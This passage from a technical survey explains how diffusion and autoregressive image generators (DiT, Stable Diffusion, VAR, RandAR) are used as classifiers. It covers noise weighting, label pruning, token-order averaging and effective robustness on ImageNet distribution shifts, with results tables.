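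Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real errors when they compared the prompts "Samoyed dog" and "Great Pyrenees dog" on a photograph of a Great Pyrenees. The error varied greatly between noise samples, but the difference in error between the two prompts was much more consistent. Clark and Jaini tested Imagen on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and found that shared noise reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of roughly 100.

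### Which noise levels matter

The label adds little at very low noise levels, where almost the whole image is still visible, and at very high ones little of the image is left to compare with it. When Li and colleagues tested single noise levels on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, accuracy was highest near the middle of the range, at t = 500.

Spreading the samples evenly over the full range of noise levels worked better than sampling only the middle levels. When Li and colleagues used only t = 475, 500 and 525, adding more noise samples improved the results little. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, found something similar with DiT-XL and 200 evaluations per label. One noise sample at each of 200 levels gave 76.8% on ImageNet, while four samples at each of 50 levels gave 74.9%. The best range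 may also differ between classes, so *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) averages over a separate window of noise levels for each class.

Instead of leaving levels out, one can weight them differently. The obvious choices are uniform weights, which Li and colleagues use, and the weights w_t from the ELBO. Clark and Jaini write the error in terms of the image instead of the noise, which multiplies it by (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t, so their "simple" weighting is the same as uniform weighting of the noise error. The table compares the two choices.

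| Model | Test set | Uniform weights | Likelihood-bound weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, 256 pixels | ImageNet | 77.5% | 71.6% | Li and colleagues |
| DiT-XL/2, 512 pixels | ImageNet | 79.1% | 74.0% | Li and colleagues |
| DiT-XL | ImageNet | 75.1% | 66.3% | Sudakov and colleagues |
| SiT-XL, a related generator | ImageNet | 68.5% | 63.2% | Sudakov and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Caltech101 | 71.4% | 71.9% | Clark and Jaini |
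| Imagen | Caltech101 | 56.1% | 62.0% | Clark and Jaini |

### When the better likelihood bound is the worse classifier

For DiT, the score that is better justified as a likelihood makes more mistakes. The likelihood covers the whole image, and most of the detail in it, such as the exact position of every blade of grass behind a dog, has nothing to do with the class. The network models this detail imperfectly, and a small error can outweigh the evidence about the class. This would not happen with a perfect model and the right class prior, because then no rule would make fewer errors than choosing the label with the highest p(x | y) p(y).

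The ELBO weights probably make this worse. They divide each error by the variance of the corresponding denoising step, which is smallest when little noise is left, so they put a lot of weight on the noise levels where fine detail matters most and the label matters least. Favouring the noisiest images too strongly is even worse. When Sudakov and colleagues weighted DiT's errors by the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio, accuracy fell to 12.6%.

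Sudakov and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a model classifies best when scored with the objective it was trained on. This fits DiT but not Imagen. DiT's noise predictor and Imagen were both trained with uniform weights, but Imagen did 5.9 points better with the likelihood-bound weights. A simple exponential curve, which Clark and Jaini designed by hand to resemble weights learned on CIFAR-100, raised Imagen's accuracy further, to 68.9%. Stable Diffusion was much less sensitive to the choice of weights, and its accuracy with the same curve was 73.0%. Clark and Jaini attribute the difference in sensitivity to Imagen's poor accuracy at very low noise levels, which they suspect comes from working on pixels instead of compressed images.

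So a better likelihood bound doesn't consistently make a better or worse classifier. A diffusion classifier's accuracy depends on both the network and the weighting, so a good result isn't direct evidence that the network models p(x | y) well. The weighting also affects accuracy on shifted data. For DiT at 256 pixels, the exact bound lowers ImageNetV2 accuracy from 64.6% to 57.7%. Effective robustness would be meaningless if it were calculated with one weighting on the ID images and another on the OOD images.

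The choice of error measure also affects accuracy. Li and colleagues tried absolute error instead of squared error, though they had no theoretical reason to. With Stable Diffusion, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.4% to 88.4% but lowered it on ImageNet from 61.4% to 59.6%. They chose the error measure separately for each zero-shot dataset, so those scores are somewhat less "zero-shot" than the name implies. For DiT, squared error was better on every test set.

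### Pruning the list of labels

A ResNet scores all 1,000 ImageNet classes in one pass. A diffusion classifier needs a separate pass for every combination of label and noise sample, so testing 1,000 labels with 1,000 samples each would take a million passes per image. Most labels are clearly wrong after a few samples, however, and Li and colleagues remove them in stages:

| Stage | Labels tested | Total samples per label by the end | Passes in this stage |
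|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 50 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

This adds up to 100,000 passes, a tenth of the full number. A removed label can't return, so pruning changes the answer whenever it removes the label that would otherwise have been chosen. The DiT results avoid this risk because Li and colleagues tested each class 250 times.

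Clark and Jaini drop labels using a statistical test instead of fixed stages. After at least 20 samples per label, they compare each label with the current leader in a paired t-test and drop the label if the p-value is below 0.002. On CIFAR-100, this reduced computation by a factor of 8 to 10 beyond the reduction from shared noise. The number of passes needed to settle on a label was also a better measure of confidence than probabilities calculated from the errors, since difficult images need more passes.

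Even with staged pruning, Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet image on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, the full validation set of 50,000 images would take one card about 19 months.

Li and colleagues reduced the time to 150 seconds by having a small CLIP model first choose 20 candidate labels, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.6%. But the combined system is always wrong when CLIP leaves out the correct label, so its robustness to a distribution shift depends partly on CLIP's. Li and colleagues did not use this shortcut for their other results, for a similar reason.

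### Faster versions since 2023

Later work has made diffusion classifiers faster, but they are still slow. In *Just Leaf It*, Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2024) use the tree structure of ImageNet's classes. Their method tests broad categories such as "animal" first, then searches only within the most promising ones. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, one version cut running time by 39% and kept accuracy about the same (64.9%, against 64.7% without the tree). A more aggressive version cut running time by 59%, with an accuracy of 63.2%. With both versions, the correct label was among the top five 86.3% of the time, down from 89.7% without the tree.

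*Noise Matters* (2025) replaces random noise with noise optimised to hide the parts of an image that reveal its category. On ImageNet, training and classification together took about 24% of the time needed to average over five random noises, and accuracy was 3.19% higher. The method needs labelled images (16 per class in that test), so the classifier is no longer zero-shot.

Techniques that speed up image generation often work badly for classification. In *BiGain*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that merge similar patches inside Stable Diffusion 2.0. At a 10% saving in computation, a standard merging method lowered accuracy on Pets from 81.0% to 73.0%. Their own method, which protects edges and textures from merging, scored 78.4%. It applies the same compression to every label, which keeps the paired comparison valid. Sudakov and colleagues also tried MeanFlow, a recent model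 that generates images in very few steps, but every variant they tried scored well below DiT at a comparable running time.

The number of classes remains the main obstacle, because without pruning, the amount of computation grows in proportion to it. Sudakov and colleagues say that diffusion classifiers usually need 100 to 250 passes per label, and their autoregressive classifier was up to 25 times faster than DiT. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, a survey from August 2026, still lists the large amount of computation needed to run diffusion classifiers as a drawback.

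The compute required also limits how precisely researchers can measure effective robustness. Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on only 2,000 ImageNet images, so its 61.4% accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. They tested DiT on 10,000 images, which reduces the margin to about 0.8 points.

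## How an autoregressive image model is used as a classifier

An autoregressive image model builds a picture from a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it, as a large language model does with text. Given a label such as "goldfish", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To classify a photograph, one multiplies together the probabilities of the photograph's tokens under each candidate label and picks the label with the highest product.

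### From pixels to tokens

A separate network, the tokenizer, converts images into tokens. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, describe the one for LlamaGen, a family of image generators based on the Llama language models. It has three steps:

1. An encoder shrinks a 256 × 256 image to a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, with eight numbers in each.
2. A quantizer compares each vector with a codebook, which is a learned list of 16,384 vectors, and replaces it with the number of the nearest entry.
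3. Reading the grid row by row gives a sequence of 256 whole numbers, x_1 to x_256. These are the tokens.

A decoder can turn the tokens back into an image, but the copy is imperfect. The classifier can't use the detail that the tokenizer discards. The tokenizer doesn't use the label, so the image has the same tokens under every candidate label, and the probabilities of those tokens can be compared across labels.

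### One pass per label

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole sequence into one factor per token. In logarithms, with N tokens,

log p(x | y) = log p(x_1 | y) + log p(x_2 | x_1, y) + … + log p(x_N | x_1, …, x_{N−1}, y)

Generating an image takes 256 successive steps, because the network needs each token before it can predict the next. Classification is much quicker because all the tokens are already known. The network reads the whole sequence at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from each prediction, and outputs all 256 probabilities in a single pass. The sum of their logarithms is the model's exact log-likelihood for the tokens, not a bound like the ELBO. With 1,000 labels, a plain autoregressive classifier needs 1,000 passes per image, while DiT with 250 noise samples per label needs 250,000.

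Small differences in token probability add up. If each of the 256 tokens is 1% more probable under "goldfish" than under "tench", the log-likelihoods differ by 256 × log(1.01) = 2.5, which makes the image about 13 times as probable under "goldfish". Small errors in these probabilities also add up, including errors on background tokens.

Because the score is a sum over tokens, we can see which parts of the image favour a label. *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2026) compares each token's log-probability with and without the label. In a photograph of a green mamba, the evidence for the correct label came from the snake's head and not from the green leaf behind it. In a photograph of a modem next to a laptop, the classifier wrongly chose "laptop".

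### Raster order

LlamaGen reads the grid in raster order, from left to right and top to bottom. Text has a natural order but images do not, as *Randomized Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2024) points out, and raster order is simply the most common choice. In principle the choice doesn't matter. For two tokens,

p(x_1 | y) p(x_2 | x_1, y) = p(x_2 | y) p(x_1 | x_2, y)

and the same holds for any number of tokens, so a perfect model would give an image the same likelihood in every order. Real models only approximate these probabilities, and their errors depend on the order.

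LlamaGen is a weak classifier. Sudakov and colleagues compared two sizes of it, L and XL, with DiT models of similar size, all trained only on ImageNet. LlamaGen-L scored 64.0% on ImageNet and LlamaGen-XL scored 55.9%, while the two DiTs scored 77.1% and 77.2%. Part of the gap comes from LlamaGen's design rather than from raster order. When Sudakov and colleagues trained RandAR, another L-sized model, in raster order, it scored 70.1%.

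### Next-scale prediction and A-VARC+

Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, argue that raster order suits images badly. Neighbouring tokens depend on one another in all directions, but a raster-order model cannot, for instance, predict the top of a picture from the bottom. Their alternative, VAR, predicts the whole picture at a very low resolution first and then at higher and higher ones. Its tokenizer produces a series of grids r_1, …, r_J, from a single token up to 16 × 16, and each grid encodes what the coarser ones left out. The likelihood is then

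log p(x | y) = log p(r_1 | y) + log p(r_2 | r_1, y) + … + log p(r_J | r_1, …, r_{J−1}, y)

The model predicts all the tokens within a grid in parallel, given the coarser grids. An image has 680 tokens, and one pass still scores all of them.

Chen and colleagues turned VAR into a classifier and tested it on ImageNet-100, an ImageNet subset with 100 classes and 5,000 test images. The basic version scored 83.3%, but its tokens were unstable. Adding slight noise to the encoder's output changed 69% of the tokens, although the decoded image looked almost the same. The likelihood also changed noticeably, which it shouldn't for images that look so similar.

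Their remedy is likelihood smoothing, which adds up the likelihoods of several noisy versions of the image:

p̃(x | y) = p(Q(f + ε_1) | y) + … + p(Q(f + ε_S) | y)

Here f is the encoder's output, Q is the quantizer and each ε_i is a sample of Gaussian noise. Using ten noisy versions raised accuracy to 88.3%. A noise standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, and one of 1.0 lowered accuracy to 39.5%, presumably because the noisy versions no longer resembled the original.

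A second remedy changes the network itself. Training on p(x | y) gives the model little reason to pay attention to the label if it can predict most tokens from the other tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned VAR with Condition Contrastive Alignment (CCA), a method from research on image generation. For an image x with correct label y and a wrong label y′, the loss is

−log sigmoid(β log [p_θ(x | y) / p_φ(x | y)]) − λ log sigmoid(−β log [p_θ(x | y′) / p_φ(x | y′)])

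where p_φ is a frozen copy of the original model, p_θ is the model in training, and β and λ are constants. The first term rewards the model for making the image more likely under the correct label than it was before fine-tuning, and the second for making it less likely under the wrong one. CCA alone raised accuracy to 88.7%, and with smoothing it reached 89.7%. The second term teaches the model to separate labels, as discriminative training does, so the fine-tuned classifier is no longer a clean test of generative training.

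The complete method, called A-VARC+, also removes unlikely labels in stages:

1. Score all 100 labels using only the first six grids, and keep the best ten.
2. Score those ten using all the grids, and keep the best three.
3. Score those three with smoothing over three noisy versions, and pick the best.

The first stage takes little compute because the coarse grids have few tokens. The first five grids contain only 55 of the 680 tokens, but these are enough to tell a tench from a hen. A-VARC+ scored 89.3% on ImageNet-100, one point below a DiT classifier with its own pruning. But on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Sudakov and colleagues measured 71.7% for A-VARC+ at size L, 5.4 points below DiT. A hundred classes contain fewer similar pairs, so much of the difference may not have shown up on the smaller test.

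Generating images from coarse structure to fine detail is not enough by itself to make a model classify well. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that diffusion models classify well because they work in this order, which suits images better than raster order. VAR also works in this order, but without smoothing or CCA it scored only 65.6% at size L, below the raster-order RandAR.

### Better generators can be worse classifiers

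Larger VAR models produce better images but classify worse. Chen and colleagues compared four sizes, from about 0.3 to 2 billion parameters. Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images, fell at every step, from 12.0 to 5.3. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. Even with CCA, the largest model reached only 71.6%.

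Chen and colleagues think a larger model is better at inferring fine detail from the coarser grids, even when the label is wrong. The label then makes less difference to the likelihood, and the model confuses similar classes, such as cocks and hens, or great white sharks and tiger sharks. LlamaGen also produces better images but has lower accuracy at size XL than at size L. But when RandAR averages over random orders, its accuracy rises from 78.0% at size L to 81.3% at size XL.

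### Averaging over random orders

*RandAR* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to generate image tokens in any order by giving it the tokens of each image in random order during training. Because the next position is not fixed, as it is in raster order, RandAR puts a "position instruction token" before each image token to mark where in the picture it belongs.

RandAR can score the same image in many different orders. The method of Sudakov and colleagues has four steps:

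1. Draw K random orders of the 256 tokens.
2. For each order π and each label y, run the network once and compute log p(x | π, y).
3. Average the K values for each label.
4. Choose the label with the highest average.

All labels share the same K orders, for the same reason that they share the same noise in a diffusion classifier.

Here is an invented example with two orders and a photograph of a goldfish:

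| Token order | log p under "goldfish" | log p under "tench" | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1,804 | −1,798 | tench |
| B | −1,800 | −1,812 | goldfish |
| Average | −1,802 | −1,805 | goldfish |

Order A alone favours the wrong label by 6, and order B favours the right one by 12, so their average favours the right one by 3. The average would be wrong if order A favoured the wrong label by more than 12. Averaging helps when the errors of different orders partly cancel while the evidence for the correct label remains.

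In tests, RandAR-L scored 67.0% with a single random order, compared with 70.1% for the version trained in raster order. Sudakov and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning every order equally well with a network of limited size. Accuracy rose to 72.6% with two random orders, surpassing raster order, and levelled off at 76.9% with 20.

A token's position in the sequence affects how much it reveals about the class. Sudakov and colleagues classified images from single tokens and found that accuracy peaked for tokens with about 70 others before them. They suggest that the earlier tokens have by then set the rough layout of the picture, but the model still has to supply details that depend on the class. Later tokens are easier to predict from their neighbours, whatever the label. In raster order, the same part of the image always comes at this informative point, about a quarter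 of the way down. With random orders, every part of the image can come at that point. This fits their maps of token evidence, where a single order highlights isolated parts of an object and 20 orders highlight its whole shape.

The benefit extends beyond RandAR. RAR, the model from *Randomized Autoregressive Visual Generation*, normally starts training with random orders and gradually returns to raster order. Sudakov and colleagues trained a smaller version that kept the random orders. With K = 20, it scored 74.1%, compared with 70.8% for a RandAR of the same size and 65.4% for DiT. *Speculate in the Right Order* (2026) lists other any-order generators, including ARPG and RLlamaGen, but Sudakov and colleagues did not test these as classifiers.

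### Two ways of averaging

The average in the third step is not the only possible one. If the order is random, the chain of reasoning from probability theory leads to averaging the probabilities first and taking the logarithm afterwards:

log E[p] ≈ log ( [p(x | π_1, y) + … + p(x | π_K, y)] / K )

Sudakov and colleagues instead average the logarithms:

E[log p] ≈ [log p(x | π_1, y) + … + log p(x | π_K, y)] / K

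The second quantity can't exceed the first, for the same reason that the ELBO can't exceed the log-likelihood. Yet it is the better classifier, as their results for RandAR-XL on ImageNet show:

| Number of orders K | log E[p] | E[log p] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 72.4% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 74.2% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 74.7% | 80.4% |
| 20 | 76.0% | 81.3% |

Each figure has a margin of sampling error of almost 2 points, because Sudakov and colleagues used 2,000 test images. The 5.3-point gap at K = 20 is well outside that margin, but the last gain, from 10 orders to 20, is not.

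Sudakov and colleagues suspect that E[log p] works better because RandAR is trained to maximise it. They explain DiT's best weighting the same way, though Imagen doesn't fit the explanation. They did not test this by training a model on log E[p].

Another reason to average the logarithms may be that this gives every order the same weight, whereas the average probability depends mostly on the most favourable order. In the goldfish example, order B makes the image e⁴, or about 55, times as probable under "goldfish" as order A does, so A barely affects the average. The log of the average probability is −1,800.7 for "goldfish" and −1,798.7 for "tench", the latter almost entirely from order A, so a classifier that averages probabilities picks "tench". With K orders, log E[p] always lies within log K of the best order's log-probability. For K = 20, log K is 3.0, so if the best order leads by much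 more than that, the other 19 have almost no influence.

The two explanations are compatible. The two averages differ only because the model is imperfect, since a perfect model would give an image the same probability in every order.

### The link to masked diffusion

Masked diffusion models corrupt an image by hiding tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. The network predicts the hidden tokens from the remaining ones. Averaging an autoregressive model's log-likelihood over random token orders estimates the same quantity as a masked diffusion model's likelihood bound.

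To see why, consider the n-th token in a random order. The n − 1 tokens before it are a random subset of the image, and the n-th is equally likely to be any of the others. Predicting it is therefore the same task as hiding a random set M of N − n + 1 tokens and predicting one of them. Averaging over all positions n and all orders gives

E_π[log p(x | π, y)] = N · E_M[ (1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} log p(x_i | visible tokens, y) ]

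where the number of hidden tokens is equally likely to be anything from 1 to N. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proves this equivalence for the training objectives. Its interpretation is that a masked diffusion model acts as an ensemble of autoregressive models with different orders. The result does not cover DiT, which uses Gaussian noise.

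The two methods agree on average but not after a few passes. One autoregressive pass scores all 256 tokens, each with a different number of visible tokens. One masked-diffusion pass covers only a single set of hidden tokens, so it takes many passes to sample the full range. Sudakov and colleagues scored the same small RandAR both ways:

| Passes per label | Autoregressive scoring | Masked-diffusion scoring |
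|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 70.8% | 66.2% |
| 60 | 71.1% | 70.1% |

With 60 passes, the two are nearly equal, as the formula predicts.

### The effect of the tokenizer

Sudakov and colleagues trained RandAR-L with two tokenizers, one from LlamaGen and one from MaskGIT, an earlier masked-prediction model whose codebook has only 1,024 entries. They first added noise to the encoder's output and checked how well each decoder reconstructed the image. With the LlamaGen tokenizer, changing 27% of the tokens barely affected reconstruction quality. With MaskGIT, quality dropped slightly after 10% had changed and clearly after 20%. A large codebook apparently contains many near-duplicates, so different token sequences can represent almost the same image.

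This is the instability that Chen and colleagues found in VAR. They average over noisy versions of each test image, which requires more passes through the model. Sudakov and colleagues instead add the noise during training, which teaches the model to ignore such changes without slowing classification. With the LlamaGen tokenizer, the noise raised RandAR-L's accuracy from 76.9% to 78.0%, matching its accuracy with the MaskGIT tokenizer. The test used only 2,000 images, so the 1.1-point gain could be due to chance. Sudakov and colleagues chose the LlamaGen tokenizer with noise mainly because it did better on shifted images.

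### How much faster autoregressive classifiers are

Sudakov and colleagues found RandAR to be up to 25 times faster than DiT when they timed both on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, with different numbers of passes. RandAR was more accurate at every running time. It needs few orders for a good result. RandAR-XL scored 78.1% with four passes per label, while DiT-XL scored 76.8% with 200. That is 50 times fewer passes, but the running time does not fall by as much. As *REAR* (2025) points out, the position tokens double the length of RandAR's sequence from 256 to 512, which increases the computation needed for each pass.

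Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage on ImageNet-100, where A-VARC+ needed 89 times less computation than DiT. This figure counts arithmetic operations, not seconds, and is partly due to pruning. Without pruning, smoothing or CCA, the VAR classifier used about 14,100 billion operations per image, roughly 20 times fewer than the 286,300 billion used by a DiT with 25 samples per label. The factors of 25 and 89 therefore don't show that A-VARC+ is faster than RandAR.

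Both methods still need much more computation than a discriminative classifier. A-VARC+ used about 4,650 billion operations to choose among 100 labels, over 1,100 times as many as a ResNet-50. RandAR with 20 orders needs 20,000 passes to test all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Sudakov and colleagues propose training a discriminative network to imitate the generative classifier, which would remove the need to test each label separately, but they have not tried it.

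## Results for models trained only on ImageNet

When every model is trained on the same labelled photographs, extra training data can't explain why one is more robust than another, so ImageNet-only models are the cleanest test of whether generative training itself helps. CLIP and Stable Diffusion were both trained on huge collections of web images, which may well have included sketches and cartoons. The ImageNet-only comparison is still imperfect, because the models also differ in architecture, size, image resolution and data augmentation. For example, Li and colleagues point out that DiT's training altered the photographs only by flipping them horizontally. Discriminative classifiers usually also train on random crops and blended images.

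*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott et al., 2021) reported an early comparison of this kind on CIFAR-10, using a classifier built from a score-based model, a close relative of diffusion models. Its accuracy was high for a generative classifier, but on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, it was at most slightly more robust than discriminative networks. The first strong claim of effective robustness came two years later, with ImageNet.

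### DiT against seven discriminative models

Li and colleagues compared DiT-XL/2 with four ResNets and three ViTs, the standard vision transformers. All nine classifiers trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.3% | 57.3% | 27.2% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.8% | 61.0% | 31.6% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 0.0% |
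| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 65.5% | 39.1% | 4.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9% | 64.4% | 32.1% | 11.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.4% | 67.5% | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 69.6% | 39.9% | 20.8% |
| DiT, 256 pixels | 77.5% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 20.0% |
| DiT, 512 pixels | 79.1% | 66.7% | 33.9% | 30.2% |

They estimated DiT's effective robustness on ImageNet-A at 15 to 25 points and wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier approach had achieved a significant amount without extra training data. They found no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

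A straight line fitted to the seven discriminative models predicts ImageNetV2 accuracies of 64.8% for DiT at 256 pixels and 66.5% at 512. The measured accuracies are 64.6% and 66.7%, so DiT's effective robustness is −0.2 and +0.2 points. The discriminative models lie up to 0.9 points from the line.

On ObjectNet, the same calculation predicts 35.4% and 37.1%, so DiT is about 3 points below the line at both resolutions. But this line fits much less well, with ResNet-101 3.5 points above it and ViT-L/32 3.7 points below. DiT, also a transformer, scores close to ViTs with similar ID accuracy. The calculation is also rough because the ID accuracies cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while ObjectNet covers only 113 of them.

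### What the ImageNet-A score measures

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that two ResNet-50s got wrong. A classifier can therefore score well on it by making different mistakes from a ResNet-50, even if it is no better at handling unusual images. If R is the filtering network and f is another classifier, then on the photographs that R gets wrong,

P(f right | R wrong) = [P(f right) − P(both right)] / P(R wrong)

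Suppose that R and two other classifiers are each right on 77% of a large pool of photographs, and that the filtered photographs are the 23% that R gets wrong. The first classifier shares most of R's mistakes, so it and R are both right on 75% of the pool. The other 2% that it gets right are filtered photographs, so its accuracy on those is 2/23, or 9%. The second makes more mistakes that R doesn't, so it and R are both right on only 70% of the pool, and its accuracy on the filtered photographs is 7/23, or 30%. This gap appears without any distribution shift, even though the two classifiers are equally accurate on the whole pool.

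The numbers are invented, and the real filter was stricter, but Li and colleagues raise the same concern, that DiT may do better on ImageNet-A because its predictions are less correlated with those of the discriminative ResNet-50.

Their table supports this explanation. ViT-L/32 and ResNet-101 are both discriminative and have almost the same in-distribution accuracy, but ViT-L/32 scores 7.2 points higher on ImageNet-A. DiT at 256 pixels scores 15.3 points higher than ResNet-101, so switching from a convolutional network to a transformer gives almost half of that gain without generative training. Taori and colleagues assembled their testbed before vision transformers were common, so the kinked baseline reflects mainly convolutional networks, the same kind of network that was used to filter ImageNet-A.

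Using the three ViTs as the baseline reduces DiT's advantage. A line through them predicts 10.6% for DiT at 256 pixels and 14.6% at 512, which leaves an effective robustness of about 9 and 16 points, respectively. Three models are too few for a reliable baseline, but they are closer to DiT in architecture. The remaining gap is much larger than the sampling error, which is about 1 point for 7,500 images.

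Raising DiT's resolution from 256 to 512 pixels also increased its accuracy, by 10.2 points on ImageNet-A but only 1.6 on ImageNet, 2.1 on ImageNetV2 and 1.8 on ObjectNet. If the claimed 15 and 25 points belong to the two resolutions, the baseline line predicts about 5% for both, so the whole gain from resolution counts as effective robustness. Both versions are generative and were trained on the same photographs, so generative training can't explain the difference between them. ResNets and ViTs like these normally take 224-pixel images. The table has no discriminative model at two resolutions, so it doesn't show how much one would gain from larger images.

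The score also depends on how the classifier adds up its prediction errors. Li and colleagues tested the same DiT networks with squared error, absolute error and the exact likelihood bound:

| DiT resolution | Scoring rule | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | Squared error | 77.5% | 20.0% |
| 256 pixels | Absolute error | 74.9% | 9.7% |
| 256 pixels | Likelihood bound | 71.6% | 17.9% |
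| 512 pixels | Squared error | 79.1% | 30.2% |
| 512 pixels | Absolute error | 75.6% | 13.2% |
| 512 pixels | Likelihood bound | 74.0% | 24.9% |

At both resolutions, scoring by absolute error is more accurate than scoring by the likelihood bound on ImageNet, but only about half as accurate on ImageNet-A. Both rules use the same network, so training can't explain this difference. The lowest score in the table, 9.7%, is still well above those of ResNets with similar ID accuracy. This is solid evidence of some advantage over ResNets, but the size of that advantage depends on the resolution and scoring rule, and part of it comes from how the test images were chosen.

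### A-VARC+ shows little advantage

If generative training made classifiers robust in general, autoregressive models should benefit too. Chen and colleagues tested this with A-VARC+, their classifier based on next-scale prediction. They used ten images per class, with 113 classes for ObjectNet and 100 for each of the other shifted sets. The table compares A-VARC+ with three of their other models.

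| Model | ImageNet-100 | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 90.0% | 81.3% | 40.9% | 46.1% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9% | 83.9% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 30.4% | 14.4% |
| DiT, 256 pixels | 90.3% | 80.6% | 38.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| A-VARC+ | 89.3% | 79.3% | 33.1% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |

A-VARC+ has nearly the same ID accuracy as ResNet-34 but is less accurate on every shifted set except ImageNet-A. The gap on ImageNetV2 is within sampling error, since each score there comes from only 1,000 images, but the gaps on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are much too large to be explained by sampling error.

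DiT's result on ImageNet-Sketch looks better. DiT is about 7 points above a straight line fitted to the seven discriminative models in the same experiment, while A-VARC+ is about 12 points below it. Chen and colleagues suggest that DiT's advantage comes from learning to remove noise rather than from generative training in general. But ViT-L/32 is about 6 points above the same line, so a discriminative model can have almost the same advantage.

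CCA, the fine-tuning step in A-VARC+, explains part of the model's poor result on sketches. With likelihood smoothing over ten samples, adding CCA lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 40.4% to 36.0%, even though it helped on ImageNet-100. The version without CCA is a cleaner test of generative training, and it is still about 4 points below the line.

The subsets are less useful for calculating effective robustness on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Most of the classes Chen and colleagues used for those two tests are not in ImageNet-100, so the ID and OOD accuracies are for different tasks.

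### RandAR against DINOv2

RandAR gives the strongest results so far for a generative classifier trained only on ImageNet. Sudakov and colleagues compared it with DINOv2, a self-supervised method that learns to describe images without using labels. A linear classifier then learns to assign labels from those descriptions. The released DINOv2 models were trained on more images than ImageNet contains, so they trained new ones on ImageNet alone. The comparison therefore evaluates DINOv2 as a training method, not the stronger released models.

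The table gives results for XL-sized models at 256 pixels. SiT is a generator related to DiT, and RandAR averages over 20 random token orders. The noise and JPEG tests use the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 of 5.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Gaussian noise | JPEG | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 82.7% | 48.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 75.4% | 34.5% |
| RandAR | 81.3% | 53.0% | 45.9% | 65.2% | 75.1% | 23.3% |
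| DiT | 77.2% | 40.2% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| SiT | 69.7% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 31.1% | 53.7% | 10.4% |
| A-VARC+ | 71.9% | 25.9% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 35.3% | 8.3% |
| VAR | 63.0% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 14.6% | 33.6% | 9.0% |
| LlamaGen | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.0% | 35.9% | 39.1% | 21.0% |

RandAR is 1.4 points less accurate than DINOv2 on ImageNet but 4.4 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, 10.5 on ImageNet-Sketch and 15.2 on Gaussian noise. The two are about equal on JPEG compression, and DINOv2 leads by 11.2 points on ImageNet-A.

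To save computation, Sudakov and colleagues used only 2,000 images each for ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch and the two corruptions. This gives a single model's accuracy a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points on ImageNet and 2.2 points where accuracy is near 50%. For the difference between two models, the margins are roughly 2.4 and 3 points if the errors are independent. The 1.4-point gap on ImageNet could therefore be due to chance, but the gaps on sketches and noise are too large to be. The tests on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A used all of the images in those datasets, so they don't have this problem.

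### Estimating RandAR's effective robustness

Sudakov and colleagues do not calculate effective robustness, but some models can be compared without fitting a baseline line. If the line rises with ID accuracy, a model with lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than another must have higher effective robustness. If we take the measured accuracies at face value, RandAR-XL therefore has higher effective robustness than DINOv2-XL on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Gaussian noise, by at least the gaps given above.

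A rough estimate of the values themselves is also possible, because the paper gives results for five ResNets, with ID accuracies from 70.6% to 78.3%. Fitting a line to these on the logit scale gives the following effective robustness, in points:

| Model | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Gaussian noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-XL | +4.9 | +0.8 | −4.4 | +5.4 |
| RandAR-XL | +10.7 | +13.4 | +15.9 | +7.5 |
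| RandAR-L | +7.1 | +12.2 | +20.3 | +6.6 |
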